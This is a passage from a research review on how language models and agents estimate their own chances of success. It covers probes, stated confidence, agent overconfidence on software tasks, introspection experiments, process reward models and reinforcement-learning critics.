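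A bolder model might also gamble more, so the experimenter should reverse the bet and award 1 point if the answer is wrong. The bet is then worth 1 − p. A higher estimate of success should lower the switching point from 0.5 to 0.3, while a greater willingness to gamble should raise it. Bets on another model's answers would show whether steering affects the model's estimate of its own success or makes it optimistic about everything. The test assumes that the model tries to earn points, which the experimenter would have to check without steering.

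### Value neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou looked for success signals in individual activation coordinates, which they call neurons. They trained a value probe, ranked the coordinates by the size of their probe weights, and discarded the lowest-ranked. With less than 1% of the coordinates left, the probe predicted success from the prompt about as well as before. They call the remaining coordinates *value neurons*.

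As Xu and colleagues note, it isn't surprising that a few coordinates are enough, since the probe has to predict only a single number. A random 1% of coordinates might also do fairly well if the information is spread widely through the activations. The predictions were only moderately good. Across four models and two sets of questions, value neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length and 0.60 for the kind of direction Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used. The 0.67 comes from the best-performing number of coordinates in each case, which gives the method some advantage. For the smallest model, question length predicted success better than value neurons on both sets.

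Ablation had much larger effects. The researchers zeroed 1% of the coordinates in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the table shows the resulting accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Without ablation, the model's accuracy was 75.2%. For comparison, they also zeroed random coordinates, the top coordinates of a probe trained to predict the next token, and coordinates chosen by Wanda, a method that ranks parts of a network by their weights and activations.

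| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The model clearly depends on the value neurons, but it may do so for reasons unrelated to value. A few coordinates of a language model's internal vectors are very large, and each layer typically divides its input vector by the vector's overall size. For example, the vector (10, 1, 1) has a root-mean-square size of about 5.8, so rescaling turns each 1 into 0.17. If an experimenter zeroes the 10, the size drops to about 0.8 and each 1 becomes 1.22. The untouched coordinates are then about seven times as large, which could disrupt everything the later layers compute.

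The value neurons may overlap with unusually influential coordinates. Xu and colleagues used four existing methods to find such coordinates or weights, and accuracy was between 65.8% and 76.0% when they zeroed the ones in layer 2. This weakens the simplest version of the objection. A more direct test would compare each value neuron with another coordinate of about the same typical size.

Ablation also hurt reasoning more than recall. Zeroing value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 93.0% to 52.8%, but changed accuracy on two sets of factual questions by less than four points. Small, general damage could also produce this gap, rather than damage specific to reasoning, because GSM8K solutions are longer than factual answers. If each token had a 0.2% chance of introducing an error that ruined the answer, 99% of five-token answers would avoid such an error, compared with only 45%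 of 400-token solutions.

Even without these problems, lower accuracy wouldn't show that the model had lost an estimate of its success. Without one, a model might fail to notice mistakes or stop at the wrong time, but it should still solve many of the problems it normally solves on the first try. An accuracy of 1.2% suggests that the ablation damaged the model in some more basic way. Better evidence would be a model that still wrote competent solutions but no longer backtracked more often when its attempt was going badly. The researchers would also need to train a new probe after the ablation to check that the remaining coordinates no longer predicted success.

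Xu and colleagues haven't established whether probes trained on different rollouts would select the same coordinates. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but don't report what it found.

### Reasoning past a right answer

Reasoning models often keep working after they have reached a correct answer. As described in the previous section, Zhang and colleagues used a probe to stop them earlier with almost no loss of accuracy. If the models had the same information as the probe and used it to decide when to stop, we might expect them to stop earlier on their own.

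It can still make sense for a model to check an answer it expects to be right. Suppose 100 answers each have an 85% chance of being correct. If checking them fixes five of the 15 wrong answers and spoils one of the 85 right ones, accuracy rises to 89%. Training that rewards correct answers and doesn't penalise length would favour checking in such cases, even if most checks were unnecessary. The model's estimate could also affect how it checks an answer but not whether it checks.

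If the model were just as likely to continue after an answer with a low success signal as after one with a high signal, the signal would probably have little to do with whether it continues. Researchers could test this by comparing answers to the same question at similar points in a trace, including some that the model went on to check and some that it accepted. If the signal were lower before the checks, they could steer it upward at that point, leaving the answer and the preceding text unchanged, and see whether the model stopped sooner.

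## What models say about their own chances of success

Researchers can also ask a model how likely it is to succeed. Outsiders have no other option for most commercial models, because the developers don't release the weights needed to examine the activations. A stated confidence can also affect what the model does later, because once it has written "70%", it can use that number in everything it writes afterwards.

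### Forecasts, judgements and token probabilities

A forecast is a model's estimate of its chance of success, given before it attempts the problem. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) used a typical prompt with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models. The model is told to think briefly about how many steps the problem needs and how it might fail, without solving it, and then give a percentage. Reasoning models can still work out the whole answer in their hidden reasoning before they give the forecast. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, therefore switched reasoning off when they asked for forecasts on short programming tasks.

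A model makes a judgement after it has answered, by stating how likely the answer is to be right. A token probability is the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, so it depends on the wording. Suppose a model answers a question with "FBI" (probability 0.55) or "Federal Bureau of Investigation" (0.40). The answer "FBI" then has a token probability of 0.55, although the model would give the same answer, in one wording or the other, 95% of the time. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the model whether its answer is correct and measuring the probability of "yes", but that is a judgement in another format.

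Of these, a forecast is the most natural candidate for an expectancy, since the model makes it before the attempt and it concerns the model's own success. A judgement comes after the answer, which is already right or wrong, so it predicts something only if the answer has yet to be checked. For example, if a model gives its code a 90% chance of being correct and a user is about to run it, the figure predicts the result of the run, and an error message can contradict it. The token probability of an answer measures how likely its words are to come next, and a word can be very likely because it is a common mistake.

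A model's forecast of its own success is at most evidence of an internal expectation. The model might write "90%" because people in its training data usually sound confident, without having any internal state that predicts success. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how the model produces the number.

### How a model arrives at a confidence rating

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced this process mainly in Gemma 3 27B, the model from the abstention experiments in the previous section. They gave it trivia questions with its own earlier answers and asked it to choose a confidence class, such as "almost certain", without any reasoning. Its ratings were reasonably good, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

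The model might work out its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer. Or it might assess the answer as soon as the answer ends, store the result and retrieve it later. Kumaran and colleagues could separate these hypotheses because they requested the rating after the answer. A token can't use information from later tokens, so any confidence signal at the line break right after the answer must have formed without the request.

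The researchers first steered the model with directions that separated high-confidence from low-confidence trials. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the eventual rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect, so the changes in rating weren't a general response to disturbing the activations.

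Next, the researchers replaced the activations of the answer's words with averages from other trials, which reduced the ratings to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations only at the line break, in a single layer, partly restored the ratings. This worked best at layer 25, whereas restoring the activations at the colon worked only after layer 30. This order fits the idea that the model stores its assessment first and retrieves it later.

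The researchers tested whether the line break carries the confidence itself or only the content of the answer, from which later layers could work out the confidence. They moved activations at the line break from one trial to another. Activations from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence answer. Swaps between trials with similar confidence had much less effect, even though they also brought in the content of a different answer.

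Finally, Kumaran and colleagues blocked particular tokens from drawing on others. Blocking the colon from using the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control. Blocking it from using the line break also had no effect at first, perhaps because the instructions between them, more than a hundred tokens long, could pass the information along. With a much shorter prompt, the same block changed about 21% of ratings, compared with 10% for the control. This supports retrieval, but most ratings stayed the same, and the researchers acknowledge that other routes may contribute. They found a similar role for the line break in a smaller Qwen model and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, as well as on mathematics and exam questions.

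The stored assessment also contains information beyond token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation in the model's ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. However, the ratings predicted correctness slightly less well than the average token probability, which had an AUROC of 0.75.

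The model seems to judge the answer after it is written rather than forecast its success beforehand. Steering, restoring or disrupting the activations just before the answer began had no effect on the ratings. Because the model's activations depend only on the text, they would be the same if another model had written the identical question and answer. The judgement therefore concerns the model's own success only when the model wrote the answer.

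### When statements and activations disagree

Smaller models' stated confidence often barely changes from one answer to another. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model answered 57.2% correctly but gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, so its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.554). Linear probes on the same model reached an AUROC between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on the layer and token. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens reached 0.701.

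The probes had an advantage because they had been trained on graded examples, while the model had not been trained to state its confidence on such examples. Cacioli tried to remove this advantage by training the model to do so. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli's preregistered plan kept only questions that the model usually got right, so nearly every target was 95%. The model learned to state high confidence on everything, and the AUROC fell to 0.509.

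Cacioli then dropped the filter, a change that wasn't in the registered plan, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. Training on the same targets in shuffled order gave an AUROC of 0.501. The retrained model gave a probability of either 5% or 95% almost every time. It was right in 22.3% of the cases where it gave 5% and 77.1% of those where it gave 95%. Its accuracy on trivia also fell by 7.5 percentage points, so the training changed its answers as well as the probabilities it gave. The training may have connected an existing success signal to the model's words, but the model may also have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

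In other models, the stated probabilities rank answers well but are inaccurate. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared models' stated probabilities that their answers were right with the output of a probe. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to predict news events from retrieved articles, and two general-purpose GLM models.

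| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting model, 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

The forecasting model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers as well as the probe did, but it was too high. When the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. This is a weak kind of disagreement, because someone with a record of the model's results could correct it by rescaling the numbers. Sarfati and colleagues did this on mathematics problems with a model trained to state calibrated confidence, and its rescaled statements had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The GLM models are better evidence of a gap, because their probes also ranked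 the answers better than their statements did. But for GLM-4.7-Flash, that advantage was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed traces that revealed the answer early.

A larger version of the forecasting model stated its confidence after reasoning, but it seems to have settled on that confidence beforehand, more like a forecast than a judgement. When Sarfati and colleagues made it answer immediately, its stated confidence was nearly the same as after full reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions. It also gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions.

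It is less clear what the model bases that forecast on. The 8-billion-parameter version answered 86% to 94% of questions correctly when one of the supplied articles mentioned the correct answer, and only 26% to 33% otherwise. A model could therefore predict its success fairly well by noticing whether the articles contained a plausible answer, which any other reader could also do.

### Agents' estimates before, during and after a task

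Predicting success matters more for agents, since a bad decision to start or continue a task can waste hours of work. Most agents are too optimistic. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read descriptions of command-line tasks and estimated their chances of success before starting. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, all the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell.

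Barkan and colleagues had ten OpenAI and Anthropic models repair real software, and asked them to estimate their chance of success again after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would go on to solve, so their estimates initially got better at separating successes from failures. Their confidence later rose gradually on the failures too, which erased this improvement. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

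*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern with newer models on 100 harder software tasks. The table shows the average estimated chance of success at three points during the work and for the finished code.

| Model | 25% of the way | 50% | 75% | Finished | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
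| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Claude's average estimate started 31 points above the actual success rate, fell to 10 points below it, then jumped back up once the code was finished. Accurate estimates would have matched the actual rate on average throughout. The drop was mostly uninformative. Confidence fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so failing attempts can't explain it. Claude may have become less confident because unfinished work looks unpromising, or because the prompt told it to look for signs of confusion.

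In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, one copy of the model did the task, and a separate copy read its work and made the estimates. The copies shared weights but not activations, so the estimates aren't a direct measure of any expectation of success inside the copy that did the task. This might also explain some of the difference from the results of Barkan and colleagues, who asked the agent itself.

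Seeing the finished code didn't clearly improve the models' estimates of whether they had succeeded. Before the work began, the estimates had AUROCs of 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini, compared with 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51 afterwards. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. In one case, a model gave a change to a web browser a 45% chance of success in advance, because it might not find the exact name of a setting. After reading a plausible-looking version, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed. Asking the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the overconfidence, though GPT's estimates fell equally for good and bad code.

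Final judgements can be much better when the agent can check its answer. In *Last Step Matters*, five open models searched the web for answers to obscure questions and stated their confidence at every step. Their final confidence statements had an average AUROC of 0.85, while no measure taken halfway through exceeded 0.60. One agent searched for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then reached 95% after it found Francis L. Bartels, the right answer. The 55% was a poor forecast for the whole attempt, but it may have been a fair estimate for the line of search the agent was about to abandon.

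Newer models still do not reliably predict how well they have done. *AgentTime* (2026) asked agents to predict their scores on hidden tests for programs they had written. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes predicted scores in the mid-90s for programs that scored below 50%, while Claude Opus 5 usually predicted too low, typically by more than 10 points. On a task involving the source code of the PHP programming language, the last two models both noticed that the work had gone badly but still predicted about 70%, when the actual scores were 7% and 14.5%.

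*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts of its own success in research mathematics. The model chose conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its probabilities were useful for ranking the problems but badly calibrated. Because the model left out everything it rated below 50%, the experiment can't show whether it was any better at recognising problems it couldn't solve.

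### Training an agent to predict its own failure

An agent can learn to make better estimates if its training rewards them. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a 7-billion-parameter agent state its confidence c at every step of a task. When the task ended, with outcome Y equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, each statement earned a reward of

1 − (c − Y)²

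If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

which is highest when c = p. An agent with a 30% chance of success can expect 0.79 if it states 30% and only 0.43 if it states 90%, so exaggeration doesn't pay.

Hathidara first trained the agent on recorded attempts at household tasks, text adventures and online shopping. The AUROC of the agent's statements about its chances of success rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Much of this came from the step number and the length of the agent's output, which have little to do with foresight. These two cues alone reached 0.79 to 0.86, better than the trained agent's statements in two of the three settings. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained agent's statements still reached 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained agent's were close to chance.

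When the agent trained on its own live attempts, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. It learned to predict from the first step which tasks it would fail. It had more difficulty telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, though in the text adventures it could do so to some extent early on. Like probes applied before a model answers, the trained agent mostly predicts which tasks are too hard.

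### Whether models act on their forecasts

A stated forecast would be a better candidate for an expectancy if the model also acted on it. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each to solve one programming task. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. To maximize its average profit, a model should accept whenever it estimates its chance of success at above 50%. Because the researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

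The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, and those probabilities predicted their choices well. This suggests that the stated probabilities reflect something the models use to decide, not just a confident tone. But when a model had to write down a probability before deciding, the written number may have influenced its decision through the text, even if its activations held no matching estimate beforehand.

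After each contract it accepted, a model was told whether it had succeeded, and the full history stayed in its context. This meets the fourth condition for an expectancy, that the outcome reaches the model. Claude Sonnet 3.5 then accepted fewer contracts, taking about half by the fifth. It became more profitable mainly because it took fewer risks, not because it got better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 barely changed. Every model's average forecast of its chance of success stayed above 50%, even with its past failures in context.

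Sonnet may grow more cautious because its results fall short of its forecasts, but the number of failures in the text could equally explain the change. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by editing only Sonnet's earlier forecasts in the history.

### Whether a model has privileged access to its own success

If models know things about themselves that others can't observe, as people sometimes do, they should predict their own success better than other models can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found little sign of this advantage. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B to predict whether it would answer an exam question correctly, given only the question. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 78.2% for Qwen2.5-72B trained to predict Llama3-70B's success.

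That comparison is weaker than it looks because Llama answers about 78.3% of these exam questions correctly, so predicting "correct" every time would have done just as well. Both models may therefore have learned little from the questions. When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's better ability to answer the questions, which would help it judge any model's answers.

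They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the graded answers of eight models. It predicted the correctness of Llama3.1-8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for the same predictor trained only on Llama3.1-8B's graded answers. The advantage of training on several models makes sense if models mostly fail on the same questions, although Ashuach and colleagues found a small private signal on factual questions.

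*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of an answer helps others predict that model's behaviour on related questions. The model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, which offers some support for privileged access. However, predicting a model's behaviour is different from predicting whether its answers will be correct.

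### Introspection and reports of confidence

The strongest evidence that models can report on their own activations comes from experiments that change the activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four criteria for introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the internal state it describes, and the model must not have inferred that state by reading its own output. The model must also represent that it is in that state, rather than just translate the state directly into words.

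Lindsey told Claude models that someone might inject a "thought" into their activations, then added a direction for a word such as "dust" on some trials and asked whether they noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the thought correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 did this about 20% of the time with the best settings, and never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injecting the same directions during unrelated questions didn't make it answer "yes" more often. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail and that the experiments give only indirect evidence for the last criterion.

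The ability may be fairly crude. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Lederman and Mahowald, who found that open models can often detect that something is unusual but then make up what it is. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that injections changed the probabilities open models gave to possible replies, even when their written replies denied noticing anything. It also cites evidence that such models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a comparable change to the input text. The models may detect only that something is off, but that could be enough for judging confidence, because a model can rate an answer lower without identifying what is wrong with it.

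By Lindsey's criteria, a confidence rating can be good introspection but a bad prediction. A model that gives a 90% rating when its internal signal is high has reported its state accurately, even if it then fails the task. Kumaran and colleagues' experiments provide good evidence that ratings depend on an internal state, because steering changed the rating while the question and answer stayed the same. An outside model reading the text could not have detected the change. In that sense, models have private access to the source of their confidence, though that source may add little to what others can predict about their success.

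Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model compares an outcome with its earlier state. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations from before the word, Claude tended to say it had intended the word. It apparently used its earlier activations to judge whether it had intended the word. An experimenter could change the confidence signal in the same way before telling the model that its answer was wrong, to test whether it compares the verdict with its expectation.

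## Process reward models and critics as outside estimators of value

Developers can also estimate a model's chance of success by training a second network to score its unfinished work, without examining the model's activations or asking it anything. A process reward model scores the steps of a partial solution, usually to help choose between solutions. A critic estimates the value of each state during reinforcement learning, and the training algorithm uses these estimates to update the model. Either network can produce a number that looks like an expectation of success, but it isn't obvious whose expectation it would be.

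### Valid steps and promising steps

The main ideas behind process reward models date from 2022 to 2024. Their simpler counterpart, the outcome reward model, gives a finished solution a single score. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label 800,000 steps from a GPT-4-based model's solutions to mathematics problems. A step was positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, such as a technically valid but poor suggestion.

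The process reward model in "Let's Verify Step by Step" learned to predict the probability that each step of a solution was correct, and the product of these probabilities was the solution's score. On recent science and mathematics exams, when the model picked one of 100 solutions to each problem, its choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

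Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues used rollouts instead in *Math-Shepherd* (2023). They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A language model they called the completer finished each partial solution eight times. A step's soft label was the share of correct rollouts, and its hard label was 1 if any rollout was correct and 0 otherwise. The soft label therefore estimates the completer's continuation value.

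The two kinds of label can disagree completely. Suppose a model has to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5, and four of eight rollouts from the question succeed. In one attempt, it writes that 7, 7², 7³ and 7⁴ leave remainders of 2, 4, 2 and 1. The third remainder should be 3, but the mistake doesn't affect the answer. Since 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1 and 100 is a multiple of 4, 7¹⁰⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1. In another attempt, the model tries to calculate 7¹⁰⁰ in full. It correctly writes 7, 49, 343 and 2,401, but never reaches the final number, which has 85 digits.

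| First step | Valid? | Correct rollouts | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainders 2, 4, 2, 1 | No | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Powers 7, 49, 343, 2,401 | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

A human grader would mark the remainders negative and the powers positive or neutral. Some early labelling rules blurred this difference. According to *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators had to find the first "significant error", which could be incorrect reasoning or a step the model would have to revise to reach the correct answer.

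In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models on different labels and tested them on choosing the best of eight solutions and on finding the first error in a solution. The error-finding score runs from 0 to 100 and combines accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Correct choices | Error-finding score |
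|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Another language model's judgement | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Rollout labels were the best of the three at choosing answers and the worst at finding errors, as one would expect if they measure how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer rather than whether the step is valid. But the differences in choosing answers are small, and a simple majority vote did better than all three (66.2%). Rollout labels are also noisy, which may explain some of their poor performance at finding errors.

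The two kinds of score also combine differently. Suppose each of ten steps scores 0.9. If the score is the probability that the step is valid, and errors are independent, the whole solution is valid with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the score is the continuation value after each step, the attempt has a 90% chance of success after the tenth step, and multiplying the scores makes no sense. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last score worked best for models trained on rollouts.

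A wrong answer can count against an estimate of a step's promise, because that estimate is a forecast of whether the attempt will succeed. If a model instead judges only whether the first step is valid, and the attempt fails because of the ninth, the judgement was still right.

### Progress as a change in value

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argued that a process reward should measure how much a step changes the chance of success. In reinforcement learning, this change is the step's *advantage*:

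A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking step a in state s. With text, the step fully determines the next state, so Q(s, a) is the value of that state, and the advantage equals the prediction error defined in the first section. In the example above, the advantage is 0.875 − 0.5 = +0.375 for the flawed remainders and −0.5 for the valid powers.

The difference matters in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the best. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and another raises it by 0.20. If the first goes from 0.60 to 0.55 and the second from 0.30 to 0.50, a search that ranks by value keeps the harmful step because it started from a higher value. They therefore ranked steps by a combination of value and progress. Their search was more than 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions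 with an outcome reward model.

They measured progress with a different model, the *prover*, rather than the model they wanted to improve. A very strong prover can succeed from almost any state and a very weak one from almost none, so neither distinguishes good steps from bad ones. Using the original model as its own prover would add nothing during reinforcement learning, because training on outcomes already rewards steps according to that model's own advantages. The best provers differed from the original model and were sometimes weaker. This design makes sense for training, but the resulting score is based on the prover's chance of success and reflects the original model's only indirectly.

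### Process reward models since 2025

Many newer process reward models write out their reasoning before giving a score, as *Recycling Failures* (2026) describes. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to label steps for a verifier that judges whether steps in ordinary mathematical prose are valid. *GPRM* (2026) scores each step using its own earlier judgements and the steps that came afterwards. Seeing later steps helps it find errors, but it also means the score isn't a forecast made at the time.

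*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores each step of a solution using the model's own computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A step's score is higher when the router puts more of its probability on the chosen experts, and lower when that share varies a lot within the step. The model then rewrites the solution from its lowest-scoring step onward. Across six kinds of task, the average accuracy of three models was 4.5 to 4.8 percentage points higher than with a single attempt, and 1.2 to 1.9 points higher than with the best competing method.

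This score comes from inside the model, but Deng and colleagues rescale its components within each attempt, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The score can therefore show which step looks weakest, but it doesn't estimate whether the attempt as a whole is likely to succeed.

For agents, process reward models focus less on whether a step is valid and more on whether it is likely to lead to success. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that an agent's action often can't be clearly judged correct or incorrect, so researchers have to estimate its correctness from eventual outcomes. *AgentPRM* (2025) scores an agent's actions by the probability of future success, which it calls promise, and by progress from one step to the next. According to *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), researchers have also built process reward models for web browsing,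 software engineering and data analysis.

Labels remain a weak point. *PRO-Step* (2026) checked the labels for an agent that searches for information by comparing its labelling model with a stronger model. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two agreed well on answers (0.82), moderately on searches (0.52) and hardly at all on intermediate reasoning (0.12). For robots, process reward models often track progress through a task, as *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) describes, and their scores can show when a robot stalls, slips back or recovers. As with reasoning traces, a robot can be far through a task and still be unlikely to succeed.

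### Critics and group averages

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that trains a policy and a critic together. The critic is usually a language model whose final layer produces a single number instead of token probabilities. PPO uses the changes in the critic's estimates, together with the final reward, to calculate an advantage for each token. It makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. Training also moves the critic's estimates closer to the final reward.

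Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the critic. The policy attempts each problem several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If six of eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.25/0.43 = +0.58 and each wrong one gets −0.75/0.43 = −1.73. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so training penalizes a good opening in a failed attempt as much as the mistake that made it fail.

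Critics are hard to train well and use a lot of computing resources, which *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) gives as the reason many practitioners dropped them. *VinePPO* reports that a critic doubles the memory PPO needs. Neither a critic nor a group average is normally used after deployment, because the policy can produce text without them and a group average requires graded attempts at the same problem, which a user doesn't have.

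### How accurate critics are

*VinePPO* tested a critic by comparing its estimates with success rates from 256 rollouts per state, using a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Early in training, few of the critic's estimates were within 0.05 of the rollout success rate, and this share never rose above about 65%. For most of training, the critic was little better than chance at identifying the most promising of five possible next steps. Its errors were also larger later in a solution. Yet it scored a high 0.7 to 0.9 on explained variance, a standard measure of how well a critic's estimates match the final rewards.

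This contrast probably arises because a critic, like a probe, can predict rewards well from the difficulty of the problem, without tracking how a particular attempt is going. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that a PPO critic's estimates were nearly the same as the average reward for each problem. On data it hadn't trained on, the critic's average error was 0.161 or 0.169, depending on a training setting, compared with 0.164 for the per-problem average.

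Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call this problem value flattening. The success rate in rollouts could change sharply within a solution while the critic's estimate barely moved, or even moved the other way. They trace it partly to the critic's training target, which is the same final reward R at every position. For an attempt with T states, the critic's average squared error splits into two parts:

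(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

Here vₜ is the critic's estimate at state t and v̄ is its average over the attempt. The last term penalises any variation in the estimates. In the failed attempt from the first section, the true values were 0.50, 0.75 and 0.125. A critic that output exactly these values would have an average squared error of 0.276, but one that output their average, 0.458, at every state would have an error of 0.210.

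With unlimited attempts, predicting the true values would still give the lowest error, so this penalty can't be the whole explanation. But a critic rarely sees the same partial solution twice. Li and colleagues also found that training on neighbouring states, which share nearly all their text, changes the critic's weights in similar directions. When they trained the critic on only three well-separated states per solution, its squared error fell by 36% at 30% of the way through a solution, and by 11% and 21% at two later points.

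*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar failure, in which a critic's value rose when the model verified a conclusion but did not fall at the step where the model made a mistake. A critic that misses a mistake can't register the prediction error the mistake should cause, so most critics are poor models of an expectation of success that a mistake halfway through could violate.

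Critics can do better with more information. In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed the critic other graded attempts at the same problem, usually one success and one failure. Its estimates improved, and a 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.3% accuracy on five competition test sets with this critic, compared with 43.5% using an ordinary one. The policy never saw those attempts, so the critic's estimates draw on information the policy lacks.

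*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) replaced the critic with a linear probe on the policy's activations. The probe was often more accurate than a separate critic as large as the policy, but it had an advantage in the comparison because it used activations from a complete attempt as well as the prompt. The probe also predicted only the overall success rate on a problem, not the continuation value partway through an attempt.

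### The argument that a policy already contains values

If training teaches a policy to prefer actions that lead to reward, the policy might have to represent how much reward each action will bring. Xu and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument as motivation for their search for value neurons, and say explicitly that it isn't a proof. It comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a policy maximizes its expected reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. A number τ, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. The best possible policy is then

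π\*(a|s) = exp(Q\*(s, a)/τ) / Z(s)

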